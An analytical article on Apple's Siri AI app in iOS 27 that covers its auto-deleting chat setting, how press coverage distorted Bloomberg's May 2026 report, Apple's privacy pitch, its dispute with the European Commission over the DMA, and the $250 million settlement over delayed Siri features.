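# Auto-deleting chats and Apple's privacy pitch for the iOS 27 Siri app

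## The May 2026 report and the app Apple released

Siri, the voice assistant built into the iPhone and other Apple devices, arrived in 2011. For most of the time since, people have used it for short spoken requests such as setting a timer or playing a song. In June 2026 Apple announced a rebuilt version, Siri AI, which holds longer conversations, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It can also search the web and the user's own messages, emails and photos. Apple released it in September 2026 with iOS 27, the new version of the iPhone's operating system, and called it a beta, meaning Apple still considers it unfinished.

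Unlike the old Siri, Siri AI comes with a separate app that stores past conversations and lets users resume them. In iOS 27, the Keep Conversations setting lets users choose whether to keep them for 30 days, one year or forever. Apple markets Siri AI as more private than its rivals, and press coverage has often used this setting as the example. Sceptics suspect that Apple also uses the privacy pitch to excuse an assistant that does less.

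Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, a guide from the public test period, describes three ways to reach Siri: swiping down from the top of the iPhone's screen to type or speak a request, holding the side button as before, or opening the app. In the app, people can search old conversations, pin or rename them, delete them one by one, and attach an image or document to a new one. Some short commands, such as "set a timer", never appear in the history. Other conversations sync through iCloud to the user's other Apple devices. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a notice dated 26 October 2026, the syncing is end-to-end encrypted, so only the user's devices can decrypt the conversations and Apple cannot read them.

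### What Gurman reported

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported the auto-delete setting in his Power On newsletter on Sunday 17 May 2026. That was about three weeks before the Worldwide Developers Conference, the June event where Apple previews its software. Other outlets quoted a few of his sentences and paraphrased the rest, so the quotations are the safest guide to what he claimed.

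According to MacRumors' *iOS 27*, Gurman wrote that users of the new app would be able to "keep conversations for 30 days, one year, or forever". Apple modeled the option on Messages, its texting app. Messages already lets people delete old conversations automatically after 30 days or a year, or keep them indefinitely, as 9to5Mac's *Standalone Siri app to offer auto-deleting chat history, launch with beta label* (2026) explains.

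Gurman was vaguer about memory. iDrop News' *Siri May Auto-Delete Your Drama and Push Genmoji in iOS 27* reproduces the passage, in which he says that most leading chatbots rely heavily on histories and memory systems to personalise their answers, but that Apple "will place tighter limits around how memory works", restricting what information persists and for how long. He gives no figures or examples to show what the assistant would forget.

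Thurrott's *Apple’s Revamped Siri Will Support Auto-Deleting Chats* also quotes Gurman's prediction that Apple would make privacy "a centerpiece of its presentation" in June. He wrote that Apple was "likely to argue" that its approach differed fundamentally from that of rivals that "broadly train models on user interactions". Because this is a forecast of a sales argument, it is weak evidence of what the rivals do. Thurrott and heise's *New chatbot Siri* both report that Apple might also promote the absence of ads, though neither quotes him directly on this, and heise adds "at least for now".

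Users would choose whether the app opened on a grid of past conversations or on a new chat. Gurman, quoted by 9to5Mac, reports that Apple's internal test versions of the new Siri already had a beta label and a switch for leaving the beta. He saw "a strong chance" that both would remain in the public release in the autumn, two years after Apple first planned to ship the new Siri.

### History, memory, training and temporary chats

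Discussions of chatbots and privacy often conflate several different things. Suppose a woman mentions a peanut allergy to an assistant in March.

Chat history is the saved text of that conversation, which she can reopen and read in June. Keep Conversations applies to this text, and its 30-day and one-year options are retention periods, meaning how long a company or device keeps data before deleting it. The same text can be stored in several places, such as her phone and a company's logs, and each copy can have its own retention period. A setting that deletes one copy may not delete the others.

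Memory is information from earlier chats that the assistant uses in later ones. If she starts a new conversation in June, asks for a biscuit recipe, and the assistant leaves out the peanuts without a reminder, it is using memory. An assistant can do this by searching old conversations or by keeping a separate note that she has an allergy. If it searches old conversations, deleting the March chat also removes the information, but a separate note can remain after the chat is deleted.

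Training on conversations means using what people type or say to adjust a company's AI models. The adjusted model then serves every user, and deleting the March conversation does not reverse the adjustment. Training and memory do not depend on each other. An assistant can remember the allergy by reading her own notes when it answers, without the company adjusting any model. A company can therefore promise not to train on conversations without limiting its assistant's memory, which some of the commentary on Siri overlooks.

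A user can keep a conversation out of the visible history by starting it as a temporary chat. According to Thurrott, ChatGPT and Gemini also leave such chats out of personalisation and training. However, she has to think of it beforehand, and it covers only that conversation. Automatic deletion needs no further action once she has chosen a period, but even with the shortest period, anyone who picks up her unlocked phone can still read the past month's chats.

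### How the retellings changed the story

The most common mistake was describing a choice as a default. Thurrott wrote that Apple might delete chats "by default" while offering the three periods as options. Entrepreneur's *Apple’s New Siri Revamp Will Auto-Delete Your Chats* dropped the word "might" and described a Siri that "automatically deletes conversations after 30 days or one year", though its subheading said users would make that choice. The Next Web's *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* listed indefinite storage among the options, but then described Apple as "defaulting to structured retention limits rather than permanent storage".

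Gurman's quoted sentence doesn't mention a default. The confusion probably came from another part of his report. According to Engadget's *Apple's new Siri app will reportedly offer auto-deleting chat options* (2026), he wrote that Apple thinks privacy protections should be part of the product and not an optional setting, which could easily be read to mean that auto-delete would be on by default. That reading was wrong, as Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* found the setting on "Forever" in the developer beta.

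heise's addition was of a different kind. It reported that the app would have a "private" mode, like the one in a web browser, in which each session starts fresh. MacRumors, 9to5Mac, Thurrott and iDrop News all follow Gurman closely, and none of them has this. It looks like a garbled version of the opening-screen choice, though heise may have had some other passage in mind. Engadget stumbled near the same spot when it wrote that Siri could launch "with the context of its previous conversation" or start a completely new chat.

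The three versions describe different features. Opening on a blank screen changes what the user sees first but leaves stored conversations in place. iDrop News suggests one modest benefit, that someone looking over the user's shoulder would see less. Carrying over context would change what information the assistant can use when it answers. A browser-style private mode would be a temporary chat, which Apple was supposedly trying to improve on.

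iDrop News took Gurman to suggest that deleted chats would no longer feed Siri's personalisation, and The Next Web warned of "a Siri that forgets your preferences after 30 days". Both outlets assumed that history and memory are a single store. They may turn out to be right about how the product works, but neither conclusion follows from the passage that iDrop News prints, which mentions limits on memory without tying them to the deletion setting.

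MacRumors also turned "a strong chance" of a beta label into a statement that the label would appear. This change did no harm because the label did appear.

### The report against the release

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June in a long press release. Its one short paragraph on the Siri app covers reopening conversations and syncing them between devices, but not retention periods. Those appeared in the test versions that followed, and Apple (2026) began the public rollout on 14 September.

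| Item | Reported in May | Announced 8 June | Released from September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping chats | 30 days, one year or forever | Not mentioned | All three periods, under Keep Conversations |
| Memory | Tighter limits, no details | No limits mentioned | Siri may personalise from a history on the device; the October privacy notice gives no time limit for it |
| Opening screen | Past chats or a new chat | Not mentioned | No sign of the choice in guides to the test versions |
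| Private mode | Only in heise | Not mentioned | No sign of it |
| Advertising | Apple may promote Siri as ad-free | Not mentioned | The October privacy notice rules out marketing profiles built from Siri requests |
| Beta label | Probable, with a switch to leave | Beta "later this year" | Beta; users choose whether to turn Siri AI on |
| Devices | – | iPhone 15 Pro and later; iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later; iPad mini (A17 Pro); Vision Pro; recent Apple Watches | The same iPhones |
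| Languages | – | English | English; five more on 26 October |
| Regions | – | Not on iPhone or iPad in the EU; not in China | In the EU, not on Apple Watch either |

Gurman's most specific claim, the three periods, was exactly right. His claim about "tighter limits" on memory is the vaguest and the hardest to check. Apple announced no such limits in June, and its October notice describes the on-device history in one sentence, saying it "may be used to personalize your Siri experience", which is compatible with either strict or loose limits.

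The private mode almost certainly did not ship. Apple's October notice has a long section on users' controls over Siri, down to switching off suggestions from individual apps, but it doesn't mention a private mode. There is less evidence about whether Apple shipped a setting for what the app shows first. Engadget's guide describes a button that switches past conversations between a list and a grid of cards, and MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* describes the same card layout, but neither mentions such a setting. Both guides predate the September release, so Apple could have added it later, but it seems more likely that the setting was reduced to the list-and-grid button.

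Apple kept the beta label for the release. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) reported Apple's confirmation of the label on 9 September, five days before release, and Apple then published a notice headed "Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant, is here". The product was still a beta in late October, when EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026) noted that Apple also classed its support for the new languages as beta. The label may mean less than the May coverage implied. Thurrott points out that the original Siri had a beta label in 2011, and 9to5Mac notes that Apple Intelligence, the wider set of AI features that includes Siri AI, had one in 2024.

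Apple seems to have replaced the switch for leaving the beta with one for joining it. After updating to iOS 27, users are invited to turn on Siri AI, and those who decline keep the older Siri. Those who accepted sometimes had to wait for the new assistant. Engadget mentions waits of a few minutes to a few days during testing, and TechRadar's *If you installed iOS 27 expecting Apple's new Siri* reports another waitlist after the public release.

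Access to Siri AI depends on hardware, language and location. The iPhone 15 Pro supports it, but the standard iPhone 15 does not. An Apple Watch needs a compatible iPhone nearby. Some features, including the more expressive voices and improved dictation, require newer devices. The only phones on the June list for those features are the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models.

Siri AI supported only English in September. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a notice of 26 October in which Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, and promised traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, is not among these languages, which fits Apple's statement in June that Siri AI would stay out of China while the company worked through regulatory requirements.

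Siri AI is available on fewer devices in the EU than Apple announced. In June Apple excluded only the iPhone and iPad there, and in the headline of a separate notice it attributed the exclusion to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro owners in the EU were to have access. By October Apple had also excluded the Apple Watch, probably because it relies on a nearby iPhone, which cannot run Siri AI in the EU. Siri AI now works in French, but an iPhone owner in France would need a Mac or a Vision Pro to use it.

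## Apple's case that privacy sets Siri apart

Apple's case begins with how much Siri AI can read. In *Keynote* (2026), which opened the company's June developers' conference, Apple's Mike Rockwell asked Siri for directions to a friend's new home. He said he had never saved the address, but Siri found it because the friend had once sent it to him. His colleague Justin Titi had Siri compare three quotes for a shed. Siri then searched his messages and emails for an electrical problem his son had mentioned, and used what it found to recommend one of the quotes.

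Someone using a chatbot on a website usually chooses what to give it, one question or file at a time, whereas Siri AI searches for information itself. Its searches also include other people's information. A friend who texts his address, for example, has no say in which assistant reads it later.

Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told the same audience that most AI providers keep people's conversations by default, "leaving the onus on you to defend your privacy". He meant that users have to start temporary chats, delete conversations or switch off whole features. These steps all depend on the user noticing that something is sensitive. That is reasonable to expect of a person typing a question about a rash, but less so when the assistant picks which emails to open, because the user may not know what is in them.

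Siri AI does what it can on the device and sends the rest to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers, which the company says keep no user data. Federighi said that privacy in AI is "non-negotiable" and that Apple uses people's data only to carry out their requests. In a press release the same day, Apple called Siri "the world's most private digital assistant".

Apple already described the old Siri as the most private assistant in *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri*, a statement from January 2025. The closest thing to a comparison in the statement is about identifiers. Apple labels Siri requests with a random string of characters instead of the user's account, and says it believes no other assistant does this. That claim covers one specific practice and does not rank assistants on privacy overall.

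Federighi's contrast between companies that store conversations and one that doesn't is also too simple. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone". If that were literally true, the Siri app would have no past chats to show. He presumably meant that Apple's servers keep no copy that Apple can read, which, if true, is a real advantage over a company that can read its users' chats. But the Keep Conversations setting controls how long a chat is kept, not who can read it. If it stays on "Forever", a person who wants old chats gone has to change the setting or delete them by hand, which is the same onus Federighi complained about.

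Siri is not the only assistant with access to personal material. Google's Gemini has had it on Pixel and Galaxy phones for some time, according to the phone site PhoneArena. Such access is a good reason to want strong privacy protection in any assistant, but it does not show that Siri alone provides it.

Apple built the models behind Siri AI with technology from Google's Gemini family, which raised the worry that Google would see users' requests. Federighi responded that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", Bloomberg reported. Apple says the two companies developed the models together and that Apple adapted them for its own devices and servers. By this account, Google supplies technology but never receives users' conversations.

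### Devices and advertising

Apple earns most of its money by selling devices, so it has less to gain than an advertising company from knowing that someone has asked about mortgages or back pain. It also has something to lose if customers find out it has been looking at their questions. Apple said in its January 2025 statement that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles, made it available for advertising or sold it to anyone.

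In *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* (May 2026), the market research firm EMARKETER also contrasts Apple with Meta and Google, which it describes as more focused on advertising.

Apple's pricing for Siri AI fits the argument. Some features run on large server models, so Apple limits how much each person can use them. 9to5Mac reported in September that most iCloud+ plans, Apple's paid storage subscriptions, raise those limits. A heavy user uses more of Apple's computing time and may buy a subscription, but Apple doesn't need to know what the person talks about in either case.

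Companies keep conversations not only for advertising but also to improve their assistants, so even a company that sells no advertising has a reason to keep them. Apple says it keeps audio recordings of Siri requests from users who agree to help improve Siri. It differs here by asking first, a policy it chose and that selling iPhones did not require.

The argument also separates Apple from some rivals better than from others. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, but Anthropic sells subscriptions and access to its models, so in this respect it looks more like Apple than like Google. Apple's business model makes its promises easier to believe, because breaking them would earn it relatively little, but customers still have to trust the promises or find a way to check them.

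### How Apple advertised Siri AI

Gurman had predicted that privacy would be "a centerpiece" of the June presentation, and that Apple would contrast itself with rivals that train on what users say. Neither prediction was quite right. Federighi's main passage on privacy was about six sentences long in a 76-minute keynote, although he and other speakers returned to the subject briefly. He criticised rivals for keeping conversations but did not mention training.

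He didn't name the rivals either. He said some companies "appear to be racing forward" and pursuing AI for its own sake. His mention of temporary chats fairly clearly referred to ChatGPT and Gemini. Beth Dakin, presenting Apple's Safari browser, made a similar comparison with "some browsers with AI that track your every move", also without naming them. Such comparisons are hard to check. "Most" AI providers could include ChatGPT but not Claude, or the reverse, and Apple would not have to defend a claim about either.

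Besides privacy, Federighi also set Siri apart by how people would use it. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) quotes him rejecting the idea that the new Siri is another "bolted-on chatbot" and calling it a conversational tool "that you use in the moment". The two arguments support each other, because a tool used in the moment needs a shorter memory than one used for long projects, so limits on what it keeps should inconvenience users less. However, Apple built the Siri app so that people could return to earlier conversations.

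When the product launched in September, Apple's notice and the press coverage emphasized capability first. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) took its headline almost word for word from Apple's launch notice. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026) also led with what the assistant could do.

The product page on Apple's website follows the same order. In November its slogan was "Truly helpful. Truly yours." The introduction below it describes AI that is integrated into the user's apps, grounded in the user's context and "private at every step". Apple also promises "your most helpful and trusted AI assistant". The page then gives more than two dozen short descriptions of features, from photo editing to calendar entries, none about privacy. It does not name any rival assistant.

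Those features do not include Keep Conversations, the setting that journalists treated as a symbol of Apple's privacy pitch. On this page, Apple mostly promotes the conversation history as worth having. It presents the Siri app as the place that "brings together all your conversations" and suggests pinning the ones people want to find again.

Schwuchow (2026) noted in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, a report for the German site mobiFlip, that when Apple announced new products on 13 October, it put Siri AI at the centre of its American marketing but not its EU marketing. One of the products, HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, did not go on sale in the EU.

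### The dispute with the European Commission

Apple has used the privacy argument with regulators as well as customers. The DMA, the EU law that Apple blames for the missing iPhone version, places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. Under Article 6(7), according to the European Commission, a gatekeeper must give outside developers access to the same operating system features that its own services use. If Siri AI can read messages and operate apps on an iPhone, a competing assistant must be able to do so too.

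On 8 June, alongside the press release, Apple published *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), a notice blaming the delay on EU regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law. Apple says it would have to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act inside other apps, without the user being able to follow and control what the assistant did. It adds that researchers have already shown how attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or to alter files.

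Federighi made a different argument on stage, where he described what Apple does with people's data. The notice is about what other companies' assistants might do with it, or what criminals might do through them. An iPhone owner could believe everything Apple says about its own servers and still want to give Claude access to her email. Siri AI also faces the risk of hijacking, because it reads messages from strangers and can act in apps. Apple's position has to be that it has protected its own assistant well enough and cannot yet vouch for the others.

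As a remedy, Apple proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent. Other assistants would use the same features as Siri AI, but through this layer of Apple's software. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU straight away and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal the company made.

In the notice, Apple already rules out the Apple Watch, which it had promised to EU users in a press release the same day. The company therefore contradicted itself in June rather than changing its plan later.

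The Commission answered the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Associated Press). He said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from introducing new products, and that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance on the iPhone. He compared the Commission to a police officer who cannot excuse a driver from the speed limit. He also called EU law "non-negotiable", the word Federighi had used about privacy the day before.

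Regnier also turned the privacy argument against Apple, saying the company was unable to develop solutions that met the EU's own "privacy and security standards", as quoted in MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* reports that, according to the Commission, gatekeepers also may not use their operating systems to favour their own AI services. Apple describes several months of proposals in its talks with the Commission, while Regnier, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, recalled "a few contacts".

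Apple and the Commission disagree less than their tone suggests. Both describe an 18-month period, which Apple calls a gradual rollout and the Commission calls an exemption. In both accounts, Siri AI would have been on European iPhones for up to 18 months before its competitors had the same access. The two sides mainly disagree about whether safety justified that head start.

Apple's description of the DMA looks overstated. The European Commission says gatekeepers may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect system integrity, provided they justify them, so the law does not demand access without any safeguards. Neither Apple's notice nor Regnier's quoted remarks give the technical details needed to judge whether Apple's safeguards went beyond what was necessary.

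Apple has a stronger case that the DMA is the cause. It offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU, where the assistant can search the same kinds of messages and emails, and the Commission describes Apple's duty to open up its features as covering only the iPhone and iPad systems. If the problem were how Siri AI handles Europeans' data, the Mac version would probably be missing too.

Some European commentators think the law is a pretext. In mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), Schwuchow argues that Apple could have launched a version without some of the extras, and suspects that the assistant wasn't finished and supported too few languages. Apple has been late with Siri before, and in May it agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American class action over that delay (MacRumors, 2026). But an unfinished assistant would not explain why Apple released it in some places and not others. Apple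 shipped the English beta to iPhone owners outside the EU in September, yet its Irish product page still lists the iPhone, iPad and watch as excluded, even though most people in Ireland speak English.

The dispute is therefore weak evidence about Apple's motives. Apple accepts some loss by withholding a heavily advertised feature from the EU, as one would expect if it took the risk seriously. But withholding the feature also avoids a precedent for letting ChatGPT or Gemini work as deeply inside the iPhone as Siri does, which Apple would want to avoid even if it cared nothing for privacy.

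Relations have since improved. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reports that on 1 July the Commission described as constructive a meeting that week between Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. An EU official quoted by MacRumors contrasted Apple with Google, whose changes to Android had led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply. The Commission's website now lists a decision specifying how Android must work with outside AI services.

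In June, Apple had accused the regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively". By 13 October, Schwuchow had noticed a footnote in Apple's marketing in which the company said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. On 2 November, mobiFlip cited the journalist Malte Kirchner, who said he had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was better than the footnote implied. The site's own guess is a launch in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5. Apple has given no such date, and the announcements it had listed by 13 November include no launch on European iPhones.

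### Whether privacy wins users

Apple's argument also assumes that consumers will prefer an assistant because it is private. EMARKETER treats this as a bet that safeguards will matter more to ordinary consumers as they learn how AI companies use data. The firm expected Siri to pass Gemini in number of voice assistant users in 2027, and suggested that this could be because of consumer trust and the close fit between Apple's hardware and software.

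Even if that forecast came true, it would be weak evidence about whether privacy draws people to Siri. It predates the new Siri's announcement, and it counts people who use an assistant, whatever their reasons. Siri comes with the iPhone and answers when the owner holds down a button, so people don't choose it the way they choose to download ChatGPT.

PhoneArena makes a similar point about distribution and says Siri AI ships by default to well over a billion iPhones. That figure is almost certainly too high, because Siri AI is limited to certain devices and regions and users have to opt in. But the site is right that Google and OpenAI have to persuade many of their users to download an app. If Siri AI attracts many users, that would show the value of being built in, but not how much privacy contributed, if at all.

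Surveys have a different weakness. People can tell a pollster that privacy matters without giving anything up for it, and a question such as "how concerned are you about your data?" encourages a worried answer. People who choose Siri AI for privacy may have to accept a worse assistant. In PhoneArena's testing, it was still not as good as Gemini, and a bug sometimes cut it off in the middle of a request. Asking people which assistant they last used for a health question, and why they picked it, would better measure the decision Apple hopes to influence.

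How people use the product would be even better evidence. Apple's premise would gain support if many people with both Siri AI and ChatGPT on their phones asked Siri their sensitive questions and ChatGPT the rest. The number who change Keep Conversations from "Forever" to 30 days would also be informative, although someone who trusts the encryption might reasonably leave the setting unchanged.

The closest thing to evidence from Apple itself is its sales pitch, which puts helpfulness first and gives privacy only a phrase at the top of the product page. If Apple were convinced that privacy decides which assistant people use, it would probably have said more about it there. The order suggests that Apple expects privacy to reassure people who already want the assistant more than to attract people to it.

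## The case that privacy excuses a weaker assistant

Sceptics suspect that privacy gives Apple an excuse when people ask why Siri does less than ChatGPT, though few of them say the privacy protections are fake. They raised this in May 2026, before the public had tried the new assistant, so they were judging Apple on its record.

### Who argued what

The suspicion began with Gurman, but other outlets paraphrased this part of his newsletter rather than quoting it. Entrepreneur reports that he thinks the emphasis on privacy might excuse Siri's shortcomings, and adds that it could obscure Google's part in the product. An article reposted on longform.social gives a milder version, in which Apple can point to privacy as "both excuse and compensation" for weaker performance. Compensation differs from an excuse because the user gets something in return for the weaker performance, as when someone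 buys a slower car because it is safer.

Terrence O'Brien, in The Verge's *Revamped Siri will reportedly offer auto-deleting chats*, wrote that Apple hoped its privacy record would set it apart and "maybe even buy it a little slack" while it lagged. He also thought Apple was betting that people would give up some convenience for privacy. The Next Web was blunter, calling privacy Apple's "competitive differentiator, and also its excuse", but added that an assistant that deletes chats and does not train on them would be a real advantage if it were good enough that people wanted to use it.

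Engadget suggested that Apple could now market its lag as a byproduct of protecting users. Responding to The Verge's report, the software developer and blogger Manton Reece called the auto-delete setting a trade-off and said a short history would make "a slightly worse product". He felt that Apple was still catching up to where the technology had been two years earlier, but he didn't accuse it of hiding anything. The trade-off he described affects only people who change the setting from "Forever".

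### Two years of delay

Apple previewed a more personal Siri at its developers' conference in June 2024 and advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. In March 2025 it postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements. Tsai (2026) reproduces MacRumors' account of these events in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*. Apple did release other AI features in 2024, including a link between Siri and ChatGPT and an emoji generator (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95*, Axios).

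Tsai's blog recorded another delay in February 2026, and the test version of iOS 26.5 brought no improvements to Siri, according to PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive*. Siri AI reached the public that September, two years and three months after the preview.

With that history, reports of a beta label looked bad. The Next Web called the label perhaps the most revealing detail in Gurman's report, and relayed his remark that Tim Cook did not want his final launch as chief executive to be a misstep. A beta label makes a misstep less damaging, because people expect faults in unfinished software. But Apple would also be openly admitting that the assistant is unfinished, and a company trying to hide its assistant's weaknesses would have a reason to leave the label off.

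### The $250 million settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple on 19 March 2025, and the court later combined seven similar cases with his. The buyers alleged that Apple had "promoted AI capabilities that did not exist at the time" and would not exist for two or more years (Elmer-DeWitt, 2026, *In Siri settlement, Apple could pay iPhone owners up to $95*). Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had already delivered nearly two dozen AI features and had said from the start that they would arrive over time (Berg, 2026, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*, Law360).

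The two sides settled on 5 May 2026, after three mediation sessions. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Apple denies any wrongdoing, and both sides agree not to suggest that anyone has proved anything about its conduct. The payment therefore doesn't establish that Apple deceived its customers. The delay is clear, however, since Apple says in the same document that it still expects to deliver more Siri features. Its spokesperson told Berg that the claims concerned the availability of two features.

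The settlement covers people in the US who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. That is about 37 million devices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claimants must state that they expected Siri features they did not get. The standard payment is $25 per device, which can rise to $95 if few people claim or fall if very many do. Apple pays $250 million in either case. The buyers' lawyers plan to ask for up to 28% of that sum, or $70 million, in fees.

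In CBS News' *Apple settlement offers eligible iPhone owners up to $95*, one of those lawyers, Ryan Clarkson, called the fund the largest false advertising settlement in history. His colleague Brian Danitz, quoted by Berg, called it "one of the largest".

MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) reported that a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July. The claims website opened on 21 September, a week after Apple released the assistant those buyers had been waiting for, and claims are due by 21 December 2026. In November the lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61 per iPhone, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). The final approval hearing is on 24 February 2027, and payments will not begin until several months later.

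The $61 estimate gives a rough idea of how many people are claiming. If the lawyers receive their full fee, about $180 million remains before administrative costs. At $61 each, that would cover claims on just under three million devices, or about 8% of those eligible. Few people claim in such cases, so owners of the other 92% may still have missed the features. In a separate case over alleged eavesdropping through Siri, which Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle, court documents predicted that 3% to 5% of eligible customers would file claims, Fortune (2025) reported.

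The settlement leaves other disputes open. South Korea's National Pension Service leads a suit by investors who say the delays cost them billions in the stock market, according to Fortune (2026). In late November, MacRumors reported that Apple also faced a Korean regulator's review of its AI advertising for the iPhone 16.

### Was Siri behind?

Commentators who call privacy an excuse often combine three claims: that Siri was behind its rivals, that Apple's privacy rules caused the lag, and that Apple uses privacy to distract people from the lag. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person can accept one and reject the others.

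The best evidence that Siri was behind would be a test that gave Siri and its rivals the same tasks at the same time. The delays are less direct evidence because they show that Apple missed its own schedule, and a company can miss an ambitious deadline and still be ahead of its rivals.

There is little disagreement that Siri fell behind other assistants. Avi Greengart, an analyst at the advisory firm Techsponential, says in *Apple’s New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal* that other assistants had become "tremendously capable" while Siri remained "relatively programmatic and limited". Bloomberg's *Apple’s AI Reboot Sets Stage for New Devices After Shaky Start* (2026) describes "years of snags". Apple also turned to Google for model technology, which it would have had little reason to do if its own models had been as good.

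It is harder to say how far behind Siri was. Reece presents his figure of two years as an impression. It happens to match the length of Apple's delay, but rivals may have offered the delayed features for longer than that, or not at all. Scribner cites his Axios colleague Ina Fried's observation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already moved beyond chatbots to agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves. If she is right, Apple was catching up with a kind of product that its rivals no longer considered the most advanced.

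### Did privacy rules cause the lag?

Showing that privacy rules held Siri back would take evidence from inside Apple, such as an engineer's account of a feature that failed because the rules kept out data it needed. The rules could plausibly have this effect. According to Engadget, Gurman reported that Apple trains its AI on synthetic (artificially generated) data instead of real user data. A company can learn from real conversations where its assistant misunderstands people, so one that doesn't use them may take longer to find the assistant's mistakes.

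The timing weakens this explanation, because Apple already knew its own privacy rules when it announced the features in June 2024. It may have underestimated how much those rules would slow it down, but it could equally have underestimated some other difficulty. Siri improved after Apple built new models with Google's technology, and Apple says it kept its privacy protections. That suggests the old models were a bigger obstacle than the rules.

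Part of the reason Google's models are better may be that Google learned from data Apple would have refused to collect. If so, Apple's rules held it back until it could use Google's models. None of the commentators offers evidence for this.

Management may have mattered too. In March 2025, the month of the postponement, Apple moved responsibility for Siri from John Giannandrea, then its head of AI, to Mike Rockwell, who later demonstrated Siri AI on stage. Tsai's blog recorded the change at the time. Apple would have had less reason to replace Giannandrea if it had blamed the delay on its privacy policy.

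Keep Conversations cannot have caused the lag, because Apple introduced it only with iOS 27. A user who chooses the 30-day setting may get a less personal assistant, but that doesn't explain why Apple missed its dates in 2024 and 2025.

The lawsuit might have produced better evidence. Apple began handing over documents in December 2025, according to Berg, and the settlement agreement refers to evidence the two sides had exchanged about how Apple developed the features. A trial could make some of that evidence public, but the case will not go to trial if the judge approves the settlement in February.

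### Is privacy a distraction?

The claim that Apple uses privacy as a distraction is weaker if privacy rules really held Siri back, because Apple would then be giving a true explanation when it cited them. One reader commenting on MacRumors' May report predicted that Apple would "cripple itself to sell a worse product", which accuses Apple of bad judgement but assumes that it means what it says about privacy.

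It is also an accusation about intent, so internal marketing plans would be the best evidence. Without them, one can check whether Apple brings up privacy when the subject is something else. Apple did so at least once, on the day of the settlement over missing features, when its spokesperson told Berg that the company had introduced dozens of AI features "built with privacy protections at every step". But the reference to privacy was brief and sounded like standard company language. Most of the statement defended what Apple had delivered, including live translation and writing tools.

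The launch does little to support the sceptics, because privacy was only a small part of the keynote and the product page. Apple's Federighi also discussed Google's involvement openly with reporters.

Apple can also reply that it was making privacy claims for Siri before it postponed the new features. In January 2025, two months before the postponement, it called the old Siri the most private digital assistant, so it clearly did not invent the argument to cover for this delay. EMARKETER describes privacy as a cornerstone of Apple's brand, and Engadget says the company has a long history of prioritising it.

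Still, Apple could have found a new use for an old argument. January 2025 is also fairly late, because ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by then and Siri already trailed it. The eavesdropping case suggests that customers had long expected privacy from Siri, but it is also awkward for Apple, because they were suing over what they believed was a violation of that privacy.

### If the suspicion is correct

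Even if Apple emphasises privacy because Siri is weaker, the protections could still be real. End-to-end encryption works the same way whatever Apple's reason for advertising it.

Apple's motive matters more where outsiders cannot check its promises, because Apple gains from being believed whether or not the promises are true. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life* argued in June that part of the security of Apple's new server arrangement would rest "largely on the company's word" until Apple opened the arrangement to outside inspection. But the same motive gives Apple a reason to keep its word, because customers who accept a weaker assistant in return for privacy would have no reason to stay after a serious breach.

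An assistant can also be more private and less capable, as O'Brien and Reece assumed. Someone asking about a medical symptom might gladly accept that tradeoff, while someone planning a wedding over several months might not. People can also want some protections without others. In 9to5Mac's *Here’s why I won’t be switching on auto-deleting Siri chats*, the writer expected the new Siri to be the most privacy-respecting chatbot available but still planned to leave automatic deletion off.

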